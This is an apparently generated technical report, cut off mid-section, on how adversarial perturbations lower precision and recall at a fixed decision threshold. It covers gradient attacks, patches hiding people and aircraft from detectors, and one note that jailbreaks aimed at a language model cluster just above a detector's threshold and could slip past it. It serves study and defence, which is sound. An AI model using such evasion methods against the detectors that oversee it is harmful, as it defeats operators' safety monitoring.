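# Precision and recall of classifiers under adversarial perturbation at a fixed decision threshold

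## Scores, thresholds, precision and recall

A binary classifier is a program that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. It is usually called a detector when it is used to find the members of one class. In most detectors, a model first gives each input a number called a score, which is higher the more likely the input is to belong to that class. (A score scaled as a probability is also called a confidence.) The detector then flags every input that scores above a cutoff called the decision threshold, written τ. Recall is the share of the true cases that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

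An adversary who can alter the inputs can lower both precision and recall without changing the model or the threshold. For example, a spammer can reword a message until its score drops below τ. The reduction in each measure depends on how far the scores move and where τ lies among them. The reduction in precision also depends on how common positive cases are.

### The four outcomes

In this report, a positive is an input that belongs to the class the detector is meant to find, and a negative is one that does not, regardless of the detector's output. A positive that the detector flags is a true positive, and one that it misses is a false negative. A negative that it flags is a false positive, or false alarm, and one that it does not flag is a true negative.

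Suppose a detector receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are positives and 900 are negatives. The negatives' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The positives' scores follow N(3,1), the same bell curve three units higher. The threshold is 2.33. The normal shape is a convenience, because it turns every rate into a one-line calculation. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the detector flags 1 − Φ(2.33) = 1% of the negatives and 1 − Φ(2.33 − 3) = 75% of the positives. In whole inputs:

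| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 75 true positives | 25 false negatives | 100 |
| Negatives | 9 false positives | 891 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is 75 out of 100. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the detector flags, here 9 out of 900. Precision is 75 out of 84, or 89%. Prevalence (p) is the share of inputs that are positive, here 10%. Medical writers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value".

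Readers often confuse the false positive rate (FPR) with the share of flags that are wrong. The example has nine false positives, which are 1% of the 900 negatives (the FPR) but 11% of the 84 flags.

### Why precision depends on both classes

Of all the inputs, a share p·TPR are positives that the detector flags, and a share (1 − p)·FPR are negatives that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

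precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

For the example this gives 0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.075 / 0.084, which is again 89%. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, also writes the formula in a second form:

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) · (FPR/TPR))

At a given prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. If a detector catches half as many positives and raises half as many false alarms, its precision stays the same.

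Recall is computed only from the positives and the FPR only from the negatives, so if 900 more negatives of the same kind arrive, recall stays at 75% and the FPR stays at 1%. But the false positives double to 18, and precision falls to 81%. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) tested how precision depends on the mix of classes in a small artificial problem. Williams trained a logistic regression, a simple scoring model, to separate two classes, and measured its precision at each level of recall on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. Williams then used the formula to predict precision for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives, and the measured values agreed well with the prediction. The two test sets differed only in their mix of classes. The scores within each class came from the same distributions, a condition that an attack on the inputs breaks.

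When positives are rare, most alarms are false even at a low FPR. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the example detector would raise about 13 false alarms for each true positive, a precision of 7%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued for this reason that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detectors, which watch computers for break-ins.

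### Moving the threshold

Once a model exists and the inputs are given, the threshold settles all four counts. As Sameni puts it, a trained binary classifier has a single degree of freedom when in use. A lower threshold catches more positives and also more negatives. For the 1,000 inputs of the example:

| Threshold τ | True positives | False positives | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
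| 1.00 | 98 | 143 | 98% | 16% | 41% |
| 1.50 | 93 | 60 | 93% | 7% | 61% |
| 1.65 | 91 | 45 | 91% | 5% | 67% |
| 2.33 | 75 | 9 | 75% | 1% | 89% |
| 3.00 | 50 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 98% |

Plotting recall against the FPR at every value of τ gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where the detector flags everything. In the example, each point has an FPR of 1 − Φ(τ) and a recall of 1 − Φ(τ − 3). Neither expression depends on prevalence, so the ROC curve stays the same when positives become rarer.

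Plotting precision against recall over the same sweep gives the precision-recall curve, which does depend on prevalence. At its right-hand end, the detector flags every input, so precision equals prevalence, 10% in the example. At the left-hand end, only the highest scores remain above the threshold. Sameni shows that precision there can approach any value between 0 and 1, depending on prevalence and on which class dominates among extreme scores. In the example, precision approaches 100% because positives outnumber negatives by a growing factor as the score rises.

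For a given set of inputs, the ROC and precision-recall curves carry almost the same information. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), a paper on forecasts, restates a 2006 theorem by Davis and Goadrich that each ROC curve corresponds to exactly one precision-recall curve, except at the point where recall is zero. Recall never falls as the FPR rises, but precision can rise or fall as recall rises. If the highest score in a test set belongs to a negative, precision is zero at the strictest threshold that flags anything, then improves as the threshold drops past the first positives.

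A detector in use has one threshold, τ, so it corresponds to one point on each curve. The example detector has a recall of 75% at an FPR of 1% on the ROC curve, and a precision of 89% at the same recall on the precision-recall curve. Its operating point is the pair of recall and FPR. The other points on each curve are for detectors that use the same model with a different τ. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. AUROC is 0.98 in the example, but the operating point cannot be determined from it because AUROC does not depend on τ.

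### Why operators fix the threshold

Some thresholds are library defaults that nobody chose for the task. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, a classifier by default flags an input when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, or when a score on an unbounded scale exceeds 0. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the library's documentation, calls these defaults "hard-coded cut-off rules" and warns that they suit few real uses. Physicians looking for tumours want high recall and will accept more false alarms to get it, so a cutoff well below 0.5 may serve them better. In the page's insurance example, the best threshold for the business is about 0.02. Tuning the threshold changes which inputs that classifier flags but leaves its scores and curves the same.

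Other operators begin with a limit on false alarms. Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes how schools and employers can do this when checking whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. The institution decides what rate of false accusations it can accept, its "policy cap", and that rate determines the cutoff score. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, applied a cap as strict as 0.5% and found that Pangram was the only tool they compared that met it without losing accuracy. The limits are looser for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety rules. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates these detectors at an FPR of 5% and at a stricter 1%, which it treats as closer to real deployment because false alarms take up analysts' time. In the running example, a limit of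 5% puts τ at about 1.65 and a limit of 1% puts it at 2.33.

The operator needs only negatives to turn such a budget into a threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes how to do this for a detector of manipulated images. The detector scores an image by counting how many of a chosen set of attack-associated internal features the image activates. Because attackers' inputs aren't known in advance, the method scores a held-out set of clean images and places τ at the quantile that leaves a share α of them above it, for example 2%. The threshold of 2.33 in the running example comes from the same rule with α at 1%, since 99% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value. The rule controls false alarms on inputs that resemble the clean set, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum recall.

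With labelled examples of both classes, an operator can also weigh the two kinds of error against each other. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), on detecting AI-generated text, picks the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives the detector does not flag. It then keeps that threshold for every new collection of texts, because an operator in the field has no labels to retune it with. In the running example, this criterion would set τ to 1.50, halfway between the two means, where the detector catches 93 positives and raises 60 false alarms. The same model could therefore have a precision of 61% or 89%, depending on the criterion its operator chose before any attack.

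Staff and equipment can also limit the choice of threshold. Sameni describes a screening program that refers patients to physicians or laboratories. If they can handle at most M referrals, the true and false positives together must not exceed M. A clinic with room for 84 referrals per 1,000 patients could run the example detector at a threshold of 2.33, but a threshold of 1.50 would send it 153. M may stay the same when more patients come, so the right threshold can change even if the distribution of scores does not.

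Certification can also fix the threshold. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies fingerprint, face and other biometric systems that confirm a person's identity. Here a positive is a genuine match between a person and a stored record, and the detector "flags" it by accepting the match. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) has the vendor set the threshold, which "SHALL be fixed during testing", and the laboratory measure false accepts and false rejects at that setting. The maximum permitted false accept rate, which corresponds to the FPR, ranges from 0.01% to 1% depending on the certificate. Laboratories measure this rate with "zero-effort" impostor attempts, in which the system compares one person's face or finger with another person's record. According to the document, the resulting rate gives no information about how the system behaves under a dedicated attack.

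In all these settings, a fixed threshold is one that the operator does not change in response to an attack. Retuning means choosing a new threshold after seeing attacked inputs, without changing the scoring model.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker designs to alter the classifier's decision while the input's true class stays the same. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines it using the classifier under attack and a reference that stands for the truth, such as a group of human annotators. The attacker turns an input x into x′ so that the classifier's label changes and the reference label does not. Many works replace the second condition with the requirement that x′ lie within a distance ε of x, which is easier to check. This ε is the perturbation budget. For an image it might cap the change to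 any single pixel, and for a text the number of words the attacker may replace. Using this limit assumes that small changes do not alter the true class.

In the running example, a positive that scores 3.00 has a margin of 0.67, the distance from its score to the threshold τ. Because the budget ε limits changes to the input rather than to the score, whether a given ε is enough to move the score across τ depends on how strongly the model's score responds to changes in the input.

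The attacker can push scores in either direction. An evasion attack perturbs a positive so that its score falls below τ, as when a spammer disguises spam. A false-positive attack perturbs a negative so that its score rises above τ, as when an impostor alters a photograph until a face recognition system accepts it, or someone floods a review team with harmless items that set off the alarm. In the table of outcomes, a successful evasion attack moves an input from the 75 true positives to the false negatives, and a successful false-positive attack moves one from the 891 true negatives to the false positives. The totals of 100 positives and 900 negatives stay the same because neither attack changes an input's true class.

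A classifier can easily resist one kind of attack if its other errors are ignored. Tang and colleagues point out that a classifier that calls every input positive never produces a false negative, so no evasion attack can succeed against it. On the example's 1,000 inputs, such a classifier would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%.

The "Type II" attack described by Tang and colleagues is an evasion attack. In their example, 3 is the positive class for a classifier of handwritten digits, and a slight disturbance makes the classifier label a 3 as an 8. Their "Type I" attack is meant to raise the FPR, but it differs from the false-positive attack defined above. It redraws a 3 so heavily that it becomes a real 8, yet the classifier still labels it a 3. A false-positive attack would instead disturb an 8 slightly until the classifier labelled it a 3. Tang and colleagues accept that existing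 evasion methods can do this, but they regard it as a separate problem because they study a classifier's failure to respond when the true class changes.

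## How a perturbation moves a score across a fixed threshold

A perturbation changes an input's features, the numbers that make up the input, such as the brightness of each pixel or the count of each word. Its effect on the score is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For features x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the score is

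w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs before converting it to a probability. Deep networks are more complicated, but an attacker can treat their scores as roughly linear for small changes to the input.

### The largest shift in a linear score

Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, and write ηᵢ for the change to feature i. The new score is w·x + w·η, so the score moves by w·η, the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every feature that has a positive weight by ε and increases every feature that has a negative weight by ε. Each product is then −ε|wᵢ|, the lowest value the budget allows, and the total shift is

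−ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = −ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. A false-positive attack reverses every change, which raises the score by the same amount.

The attacker can shift any input's score by up to ε‖w‖₁, so at a fixed threshold it can flip a decision exactly when the input's margin is smaller than that (leaving aside exact ties). This assumes that every feature can change by the full ε in the direction the attacker needs. A pixel that is already black cannot get darker, so the largest possible shift on an image can be smaller.

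### Random noise and adversarial perturbations

A linear detector with 10,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.01, has a score variance of 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, the same as each class in the running example. The weights' absolute values add up to 100, so a budget of ε = 0.01 per feature, a hundredth of a feature's standard deviation, lets the attacker move the score by 1, a full standard deviation. This can lower the positive that scores 3.00 to 2.00, below the threshold of 2.33. Since its margin is 0.67, a budget of 0.0067 is enough to bring it down to the threshold.

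Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.01, each product is +0.0001 or −0.0001, and most of them cancel. The standard deviation of their sum is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the adversarial shift. Moving the score by 0.67 would require a sum 67 standard deviations from its mean.

The gap between the two widens with the number of features. In each row below, the features have equal weights, chosen so that the score keeps a standard deviation of 1:

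| Features | Weight of each | Largest shift at ε = 0.01 | Standard deviation of the shift from random ±0.01 noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

This argument is known as the linear explanation of adversarial examples, and it comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Earlier researchers had suspected that neural networks were vulnerable because they were extremely nonlinear, or because they had overfitted their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a plain linear model has the same weakness if its inputs have enough features. If the average absolute weight is m, the largest shift is εmn, which grows with the number of features n while no single feature changes by more than ε. (In the table the shift grows only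 with the square root of n, because the weights shrink as features are added.)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Another experiment compared training on random noise with training on adversarial noise, which lines up with the network's weights. An ordinary neural network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training on digits with random ±ε noise lowered this only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial digits lowered it to 17.9%.

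The budget an attacker needs also depends on how the difference between the classes is spread over the features, and it is larger when the classes differ strongly in a few features than when the detector adds up thousands of small differences. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) considers a linear detector for two classes whose average inputs are μ and −μ, with normally distributed noise and a threshold halfway between them. Without a defence, the detector is wrong at least half the time once ε exceeds ‖μ‖²/‖μ‖₁, where ‖μ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of μ. If the 10,000-feature detector produces the scores of the running example, each feature's average differs by 0.03 between the classes. Each entry of μ is half that difference, 0.015, and the formula gives a critical budget of 0.015 as well. That budget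 shifts the score by 1.5, the distance from the positives' mean of 3 to the midpoint. With the threshold at 2.33, a budget of 0.0067 is enough to move the average positive to the threshold.

### Gradient steps on a deep network

In a deep network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so no single list of weights describes the score. But at any given input, the attacker can compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. The gradient of a linear model is w at every input. The attacker computes a network's gradient by backpropagation, the procedure also used to train it.

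Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction. On logistic regression, this is the most damaging perturbation that the per-feature budget allows. On a network it is an approximation, because the slopes change as the input moves. Most later attacks therefore take many small steps. One common version, projected gradient descent (PGD), lowers a score as follows:

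1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current input.
2. Move each feature a small distance in the direction that lowers the score.
3. If any feature is now more than ε from its original value, or outside its valid range, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Compute a new gradient at the new input and repeat, until the score stops falling or the allotted number of steps runs out.

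Gradient-based evasion is older than the fast gradient sign method. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent against both linear and nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013). Earlier work on evasion had covered only linear classifiers and a related group with simple boundaries. Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file's structure. Removing a keyword could corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add them, and the budget limited the total number added. Under that kind of budget, the best attack on a linear model puts everything into the feature whose weight helps the attacker most. The attack did this by adding the same keyword until its count reached a cap. With the false positive rate held at 0.5%, five to ten added keywords got almost any malicious file past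 a linear detector.

The neural networks in the same test at first seemed much harder to evade, partly because the attacker's search was weak. Their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attacker's objective, which rewarded files that resembled known legitimate ones. This led the search out of the flat regions, and many more files evaded detection within the same budget.

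The shift an attacker can achieve varies with the gradient. Suppose two positives in the running example both score 3.00, and the absolute values of the slopes add up to 100 at the first and 20 at the second. At ε = 0.01, the linear approximation gives shifts of 1 and 0.2. Both positives have a margin of 0.67 above the threshold of 2.33, so the attacker can push only the first below it. For a network, a decision still flips when the margin is smaller than the achievable shift, but the shift has to be calculated separately for each input.

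The linear approximation can also fail within the perturbation budget. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into regions and the score is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many such regions, and that paths in the fast gradient sign direction crossed more of them than paths in random directions. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation's basic assumption, and it is good evidence against the idea that a network behaves like one linear model around each input. The calculation for fully linear scores is unaffected, and attacks that take many steps do not rely on the assumption because they recompute the gradient after each step.

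A perturbation built for one model usually moves another model's score less. Suppose a second detector has 10,000 weights of the same magnitude as the first detector's, but only 60% of them have the same sign. The matching weights lower its score by 0.6 and the others raise it by 0.4, so the score shifts by −0.2 instead of −1.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much less often attacks succeed against detectors other than the one they were built on. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images and perturbed 2,000 such images against each, changing no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps (ε = 8/255). They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW–EOT, a gradient attack that also applies small random rotations, shifts and other changes to the image while it searches.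 Against the detector they were built on, AutoAttack and CW–EOT succeeded on average for 99.78% and 99.96% of the images that the detector had caught before the attack. Against the other detectors, the averages were 7.21% and 19.52%. These lower figures are for an attacker who uses a single source detector without knowing how well it matches the target. The average rose to 96.37% when an image counted as a success if any of the perturbed versions made on other detectors evaded the target.

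### Logits and probabilities

Many detectors convert their raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. The raw score is then called a logit, and the two are related by

logit = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, 0.9 to 2.20 and 0.99 to 4.60. The conversion squeezes large logits into a narrow range near 1, so the same shift in the logit can produce a large or a tiny change in the probability. For a shift of −3:

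| Probability before | Logit before | Logit after | Probability after | Below 0.9? | Below 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 6.21 | 0.998 | No | No |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.60 | 0.83 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.06 | 0.49 | Yes | Yes |

The attack lowers each input's logit by 3. The input that starts at 0.99 therefore falls below a threshold of 0.9, where its logit margin is 2.40, but stays above a threshold of 0.5, where its margin is 4.60. The probability of the input that starts at 0.9999 barely changes, although its logit falls by the same amount. A small fall in a reported probability is therefore poor evidence that an attack was weak. Mamede and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the margin as logit(p) − logit(τ), which measures distance on the scale where the model adds up its evidence.

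The squeezing also affects the attacker's search. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. An attacker who follows the gradient of the probability may therefore stall on the most confident detections, even when the logit would be easy to lower. Following the gradient of the logit removes this cause of stalling. Both scales rank inputs in the same order, so switching to the logit does not change which perturbations count as successful.

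Some attacks appear to shift logits much further than the shifts in the table. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) measured this indirectly, by applying a median filter, which smooths out isolated pixel changes, and recording how far a detector's logit moved. In a pilot with 100 images in each category, the logit moved by an average of 31.06 on adversarial images and 0.85 on real ones. For comparison, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99 are 9.2 logits apart. The pilot was small, and the filter and the attack may move the logit by different amounts.

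### Stopping at the threshold or spending the whole budget

An attacker who knows the threshold τ can either make the smallest change that moves the score across it or push the score as far as the perturbation budget allows, regardless of where τ is.

In the running example, let the largest shift be 1. Some individual positives would end up at these scores:

| Score before the attack | Attacker stops at the threshold | Attacker spends the whole budget |
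|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (already missed) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.50 | just below 2.33 | 1.50 |
| 3.00 | just below 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 4.00 | 4.00 (attacker gives up) | 3.00 |

At a threshold of 2.33, both objectives lead to the same decisions and so the same loss of recall, but they produce very different score distributions. The attacker who stops early moves about 38 positives into a cluster just under 2.33, leaving a gap from 2.33 to 3.33 and scores above 3.33 unchanged. The attacker who always uses the full perturbation budget shifts the whole distribution from N(3,1) to N(2,1), which keeps its bell shape, with no cluster or gap.

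Biggio and colleagues argued that stopping just past the boundary is a poor strategy, because a defender can defeat it "by slightly adjusting the decision threshold". If the attacker had stopped at a score of 2.32, for example, lowering the threshold to 2.30 would catch most of the adversarial examples. They recommended minimising the score within the perturbation budget instead. Stopping early still changes the image or text the least, which is an advantage for attackers who care about appearance.

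An attacker can also aim for a chosen distance beyond the threshold. The CW–EOT attack of Mamede and colleagues sets this distance with a parameter κ, which they fixed at 1. Once the logit is 1 below the threshold's logit, lowering the score further no longer improves the attack's objective. This point corresponds to a probability of about 0.27 for a threshold of 0.5 and about 0.77 for a threshold of 0.9. The margin makes the attack less sensitive to small changes in the image or the threshold, but it uses more of the perturbation budget.

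A perturbation that pushes an input far past the decision boundary can make a model highly confident in a wrong answer. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, the ordinary network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested whether low confidence could identify attacked images. Under PGD, the probability that a clean image received higher confidence than an attacked one was 0.370 at ε = 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence carried no information. At the largest budget, attacked images nearly always had the higher confidence, so an operator who checked low-confidence predictions would have examined mostly clean images.

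When an attacker perturbs inputs from both classes, the scores of the two classes can merge or swap places. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) ran PGD at 8/255 on both real and generated images against five detectors of AI-generated images. The scores of the two classes became indistinguishable for UFD, FreqNet and NPR, while FatFormer and C2P-CLIP misclassified nearly all the images.

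### Measured movements in confidence

Object detectors provide some of the clearest records of scores crossing a threshold, because they attach a confidence to every object they mark. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, studied whether a printed pattern on an aircraft could hide it from YOLOv2, a widely used detector. They optimised a patch to minimise the highest object confidence in each image, with no target at which to stop. As a control, they used patches of random coloured noise, since covering part of an aircraft makes it harder to recognise in any case. In an example with several jet fighters and a threshold of 0.4, the confidences were as follows, with the logits added for comparison:

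| | Confidence | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch, detected jets | 0.45 to 0.78 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
| Threshold | 0.40 | −0.4 |
| Random patch, one missed jet | 0.23 | −1.2 |
| Adversarial patch, highest jet | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Adversarial patch, other jets | 0.01 to 0.04 | −4.6 to −3.2 |

Most of the jets with random patches had scores not far above the threshold, so even a modest drop would have put some of them below it. The adversarial patches lowered scores much more. With those patches, a detector would have needed a threshold below 0.04 to flag any jet other than the highest-scoring one.

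Results from the full test set of about 850 images support the example. Adhikari and colleagues reported average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve in one number. With a small patch, one tenth as wide and high as the box around the aircraft, average precision was 94.0% when the patch contained random noise and 37.8% when it contained the adversarial pattern. With a patch twice as wide and high, the figures were 52.3% and 5.6%, so much of the larger patch's effect came from covering the aircraft. At a threshold that gave 80% precision, the large adversarial patch reduced recall to zero. The researchers added the patches to the images digitally and did not test a printed one on a real aircraft. They also treated the detector's output on the unaltered images as the truth, so they measured how many of those detections the patches removed.

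An attacker using a patch can change the pixels inside it as much as printing allows but cannot change the rest of the image, unlike an attacker under the per-feature limit used earlier. The attack in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, by Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), instead spread faint changes across the boxes a detector had drawn around objects. Each iteration computed the gradient of the detector's training loss, changed the pixels inside the boxes to raise that loss, and ran the detector again. The attacker could stop at a chosen success rate or a chosen amount of visible distortion.

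Pham and colleagues tracked an attack on two images at detector thresholds of 0.50 and 0.25. On an image whose objects did not overlap, the detector marked nothing at 0.50 after 90 iterations, but at 0.25 it still drew inaccurate boxes. An image of a person holding an orange, whose boxes overlapped, took about 580 iterations at 0.50. Two images are too few to establish a pattern, but in a broader comparison, at a 97% success rate, the attack also had to distort images more when the detector's threshold was lower. The margin rule predicts this, because a detection's score must drop further to fall below a lower threshold.

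More recent detectors still differ widely in how often a patch can hide a person from them. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, trained a separate patch against each of eleven models to hide a person from it. They counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch, so covering the person alone could not count as success. At thresholds of 0.5 or 0.3, depending on their type, the six conventional detectors lost between 18.2% and 78.3% of these people. YOLO11s, at a threshold of 0.5, was the most vulnerable. In 72.8% of its images no box remained above the threshold, and in another 5.5% a box remained but in the wrong place.

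The other five were vision-language models, which write a box's position as text and have no confidence threshold. In two of them, a single token (a unit of generated text) must come before any box, and lowering its probability usually removed the box. The remaining three wrote coordinates as ordinary text, so suppressing the output rarely stopped them from reporting a box. On the main test images, these three lost between 9.2% and 20.1% of the people, almost always because they placed the box somewhere else. Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box potentially more dangerous than a missing one, because the system that receives it may have no sign of the error.

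## How recall falls when positives are perturbed

An evasion attack costs the detector a positive when it lowers that positive's score by more than its margin. At a fixed threshold τ, recall under attack is therefore the share of positives whose margin exceeds the shift:

recall under attack = share of positives with (score − τ) > shift

Positives that the detector already missed have negative margins, so they stay missed. If an attack lowers every positive's score in the running example by the same amount d, the positives' scores move from N(3,1) to N(3 − d, 1). With the threshold still at 2.33,

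recall under attack = 1 − Φ(2.33 − (3 − d)) = 1 − Φ(d − 0.67)

| Shift d | Recall | FPR | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1% | – |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1% | 24% |
| 1 | 37% | 1% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 1% | 73% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 88% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 99% |

The FPR stays at 1% because the attack doesn't change the 900 negatives. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 75 originally caught positives that the detector now misses. A shift of 1 is a third of the distance between the two classes' means, but it causes the detector to miss half of the positives it originally caught.

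These figures assume that every positive comes from an attacker. If only half do, a shift of 1 leaves recall at 56%, the average of 75% and 37%. The figures also assume that every positive's score shifts by the same amount. If an attack instead lowers the scores of a random half of the positives by 2 and doesn't affect the rest, the average shift is still 1, but recall is 42% instead of 37%.

Real shifts in confidence can vary widely between objects. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) measured an object detector's confidence in several objects behind adversarial patches of different sizes. With a 7 cm square patch, average confidence was 0.17 for a person and close to 0 for a bottle, but 0.52 for a plant and 0.86 for a tennis racket. At a threshold of 0.5 and these average scores, the detector would miss the person and the bottle but still detect the plant and the tennis racket. An 11 cm square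 patch lowered confidence in the tennis racket to 0.09, so the detector would miss it too.

### Positives just above the threshold

When the shift grows slightly, the classifier also misses the positives whose scores were just too high for the smaller shift to push below the threshold. In the running example, the first 0.1 of shift pushes about three positives below the threshold. Recall falls fastest around a shift of 0.67, where the middle of the bell curve crosses the threshold and each further 0.1 removes four. By a shift of 2, few positives remain above the threshold, and another 0.1 removes only one or two.

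Actual scores can be far more concentrated than they would be in a normal distribution. For one family of jailbreaks aimed at the language model Llama-2, *Beyond AUROC* found that a detector caught 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% and 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. Nearly 90% of these jailbreaks therefore scored between the two thresholds, which would be only 0.17 standard deviations apart if the negatives' scores were normally distributed. Lowering the threshold by the same amount in the running example would raise recall from 92% to 94%. If the detector used the lower of its two thresholds, an attacker who reduced every jailbreak's score by the gap between them would cut recall from 100% to about 11%.

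### Why a stricter threshold makes evasion easier

Raising the threshold shortens every margin by the same amount, so the positives that still clear it have less room to fall. The next table applies a shift of 1 to the running example at each of the thresholds introduced earlier:

| Threshold τ | FPR | Recall before | Recall after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 98% | 84% | 14% |
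| 1.50 | 7% | 93% | 69% | 26% |
| 1.65 | 5% | 91% | 64% | 30% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 37% | 50% |
| 3.00 | 0.1% | 50% | 16% | 68% |

Tightening the false alarm limit from 5% to 1% lowers recall by 16 points on unaltered positives and by 27 points on adversarially perturbed ones.

For a given shift, raising the threshold never increases recall under attack. The attack success rate (ASR) usually rises with the threshold, but it can fall if the positives form separate groups. Suppose half of them score 2.5 and half score 10. With a threshold of 2, a shift of 1 pushes the lower group below the threshold, so the ASR is 50%. With a threshold of 3, the detector already misses the lower group before the attack, and the same shift leaves the upper group above the threshold, so the ASR is zero.

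Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a detector of malicious Windows programs that converts each program into an image and scores it with a neural network, which its operator retrains as new malware appears. They set thresholds for three false positive rates (FPRs) on harmless programs, then ran PGD, the many-step gradient attack, on the images. Against a version they had trained to resist such attacks, PGD at ε = 2/255 succeeded for an average of 18% of the malware at an FPR of 2%, 27% at 1% and 40% at 0.5%.

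The three averages come from different sets of files because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their models caught at the given FPR. For August 2024, there were 453 such files at an FPR of 2% and 97 at 0.5%. The success rate was higher on the smaller set, even though it contained the malware that the models detected most confidently. Against the undefended detector, PGD succeeded every time at all three thresholds because it could lower each score by more than the margin at even the most lenient threshold.

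### A patch that hides people from a camera

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, measured how much recall fell for people carrying an adversarial pattern. They designed a patch about 40 cm square that a person could print and hold in front of their body to hide from the object detector YOLOv2. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 computes an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object, and a class score for each kind of object. Thys and colleagues started with random pixels and used the gradient to change them so that the highest score in the image fell. They tried lowering the objectness score, the score for the class "person", and the product of the two.

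Their objective also favoured smooth patterns and printable colours. During the search they rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise and varied its brightness and contrast, so that it would still work in front of a real camera.

They chose a threshold of 0.4 from the detector's precision-recall curve on unaltered photographs of pedestrians and kept it for every test:

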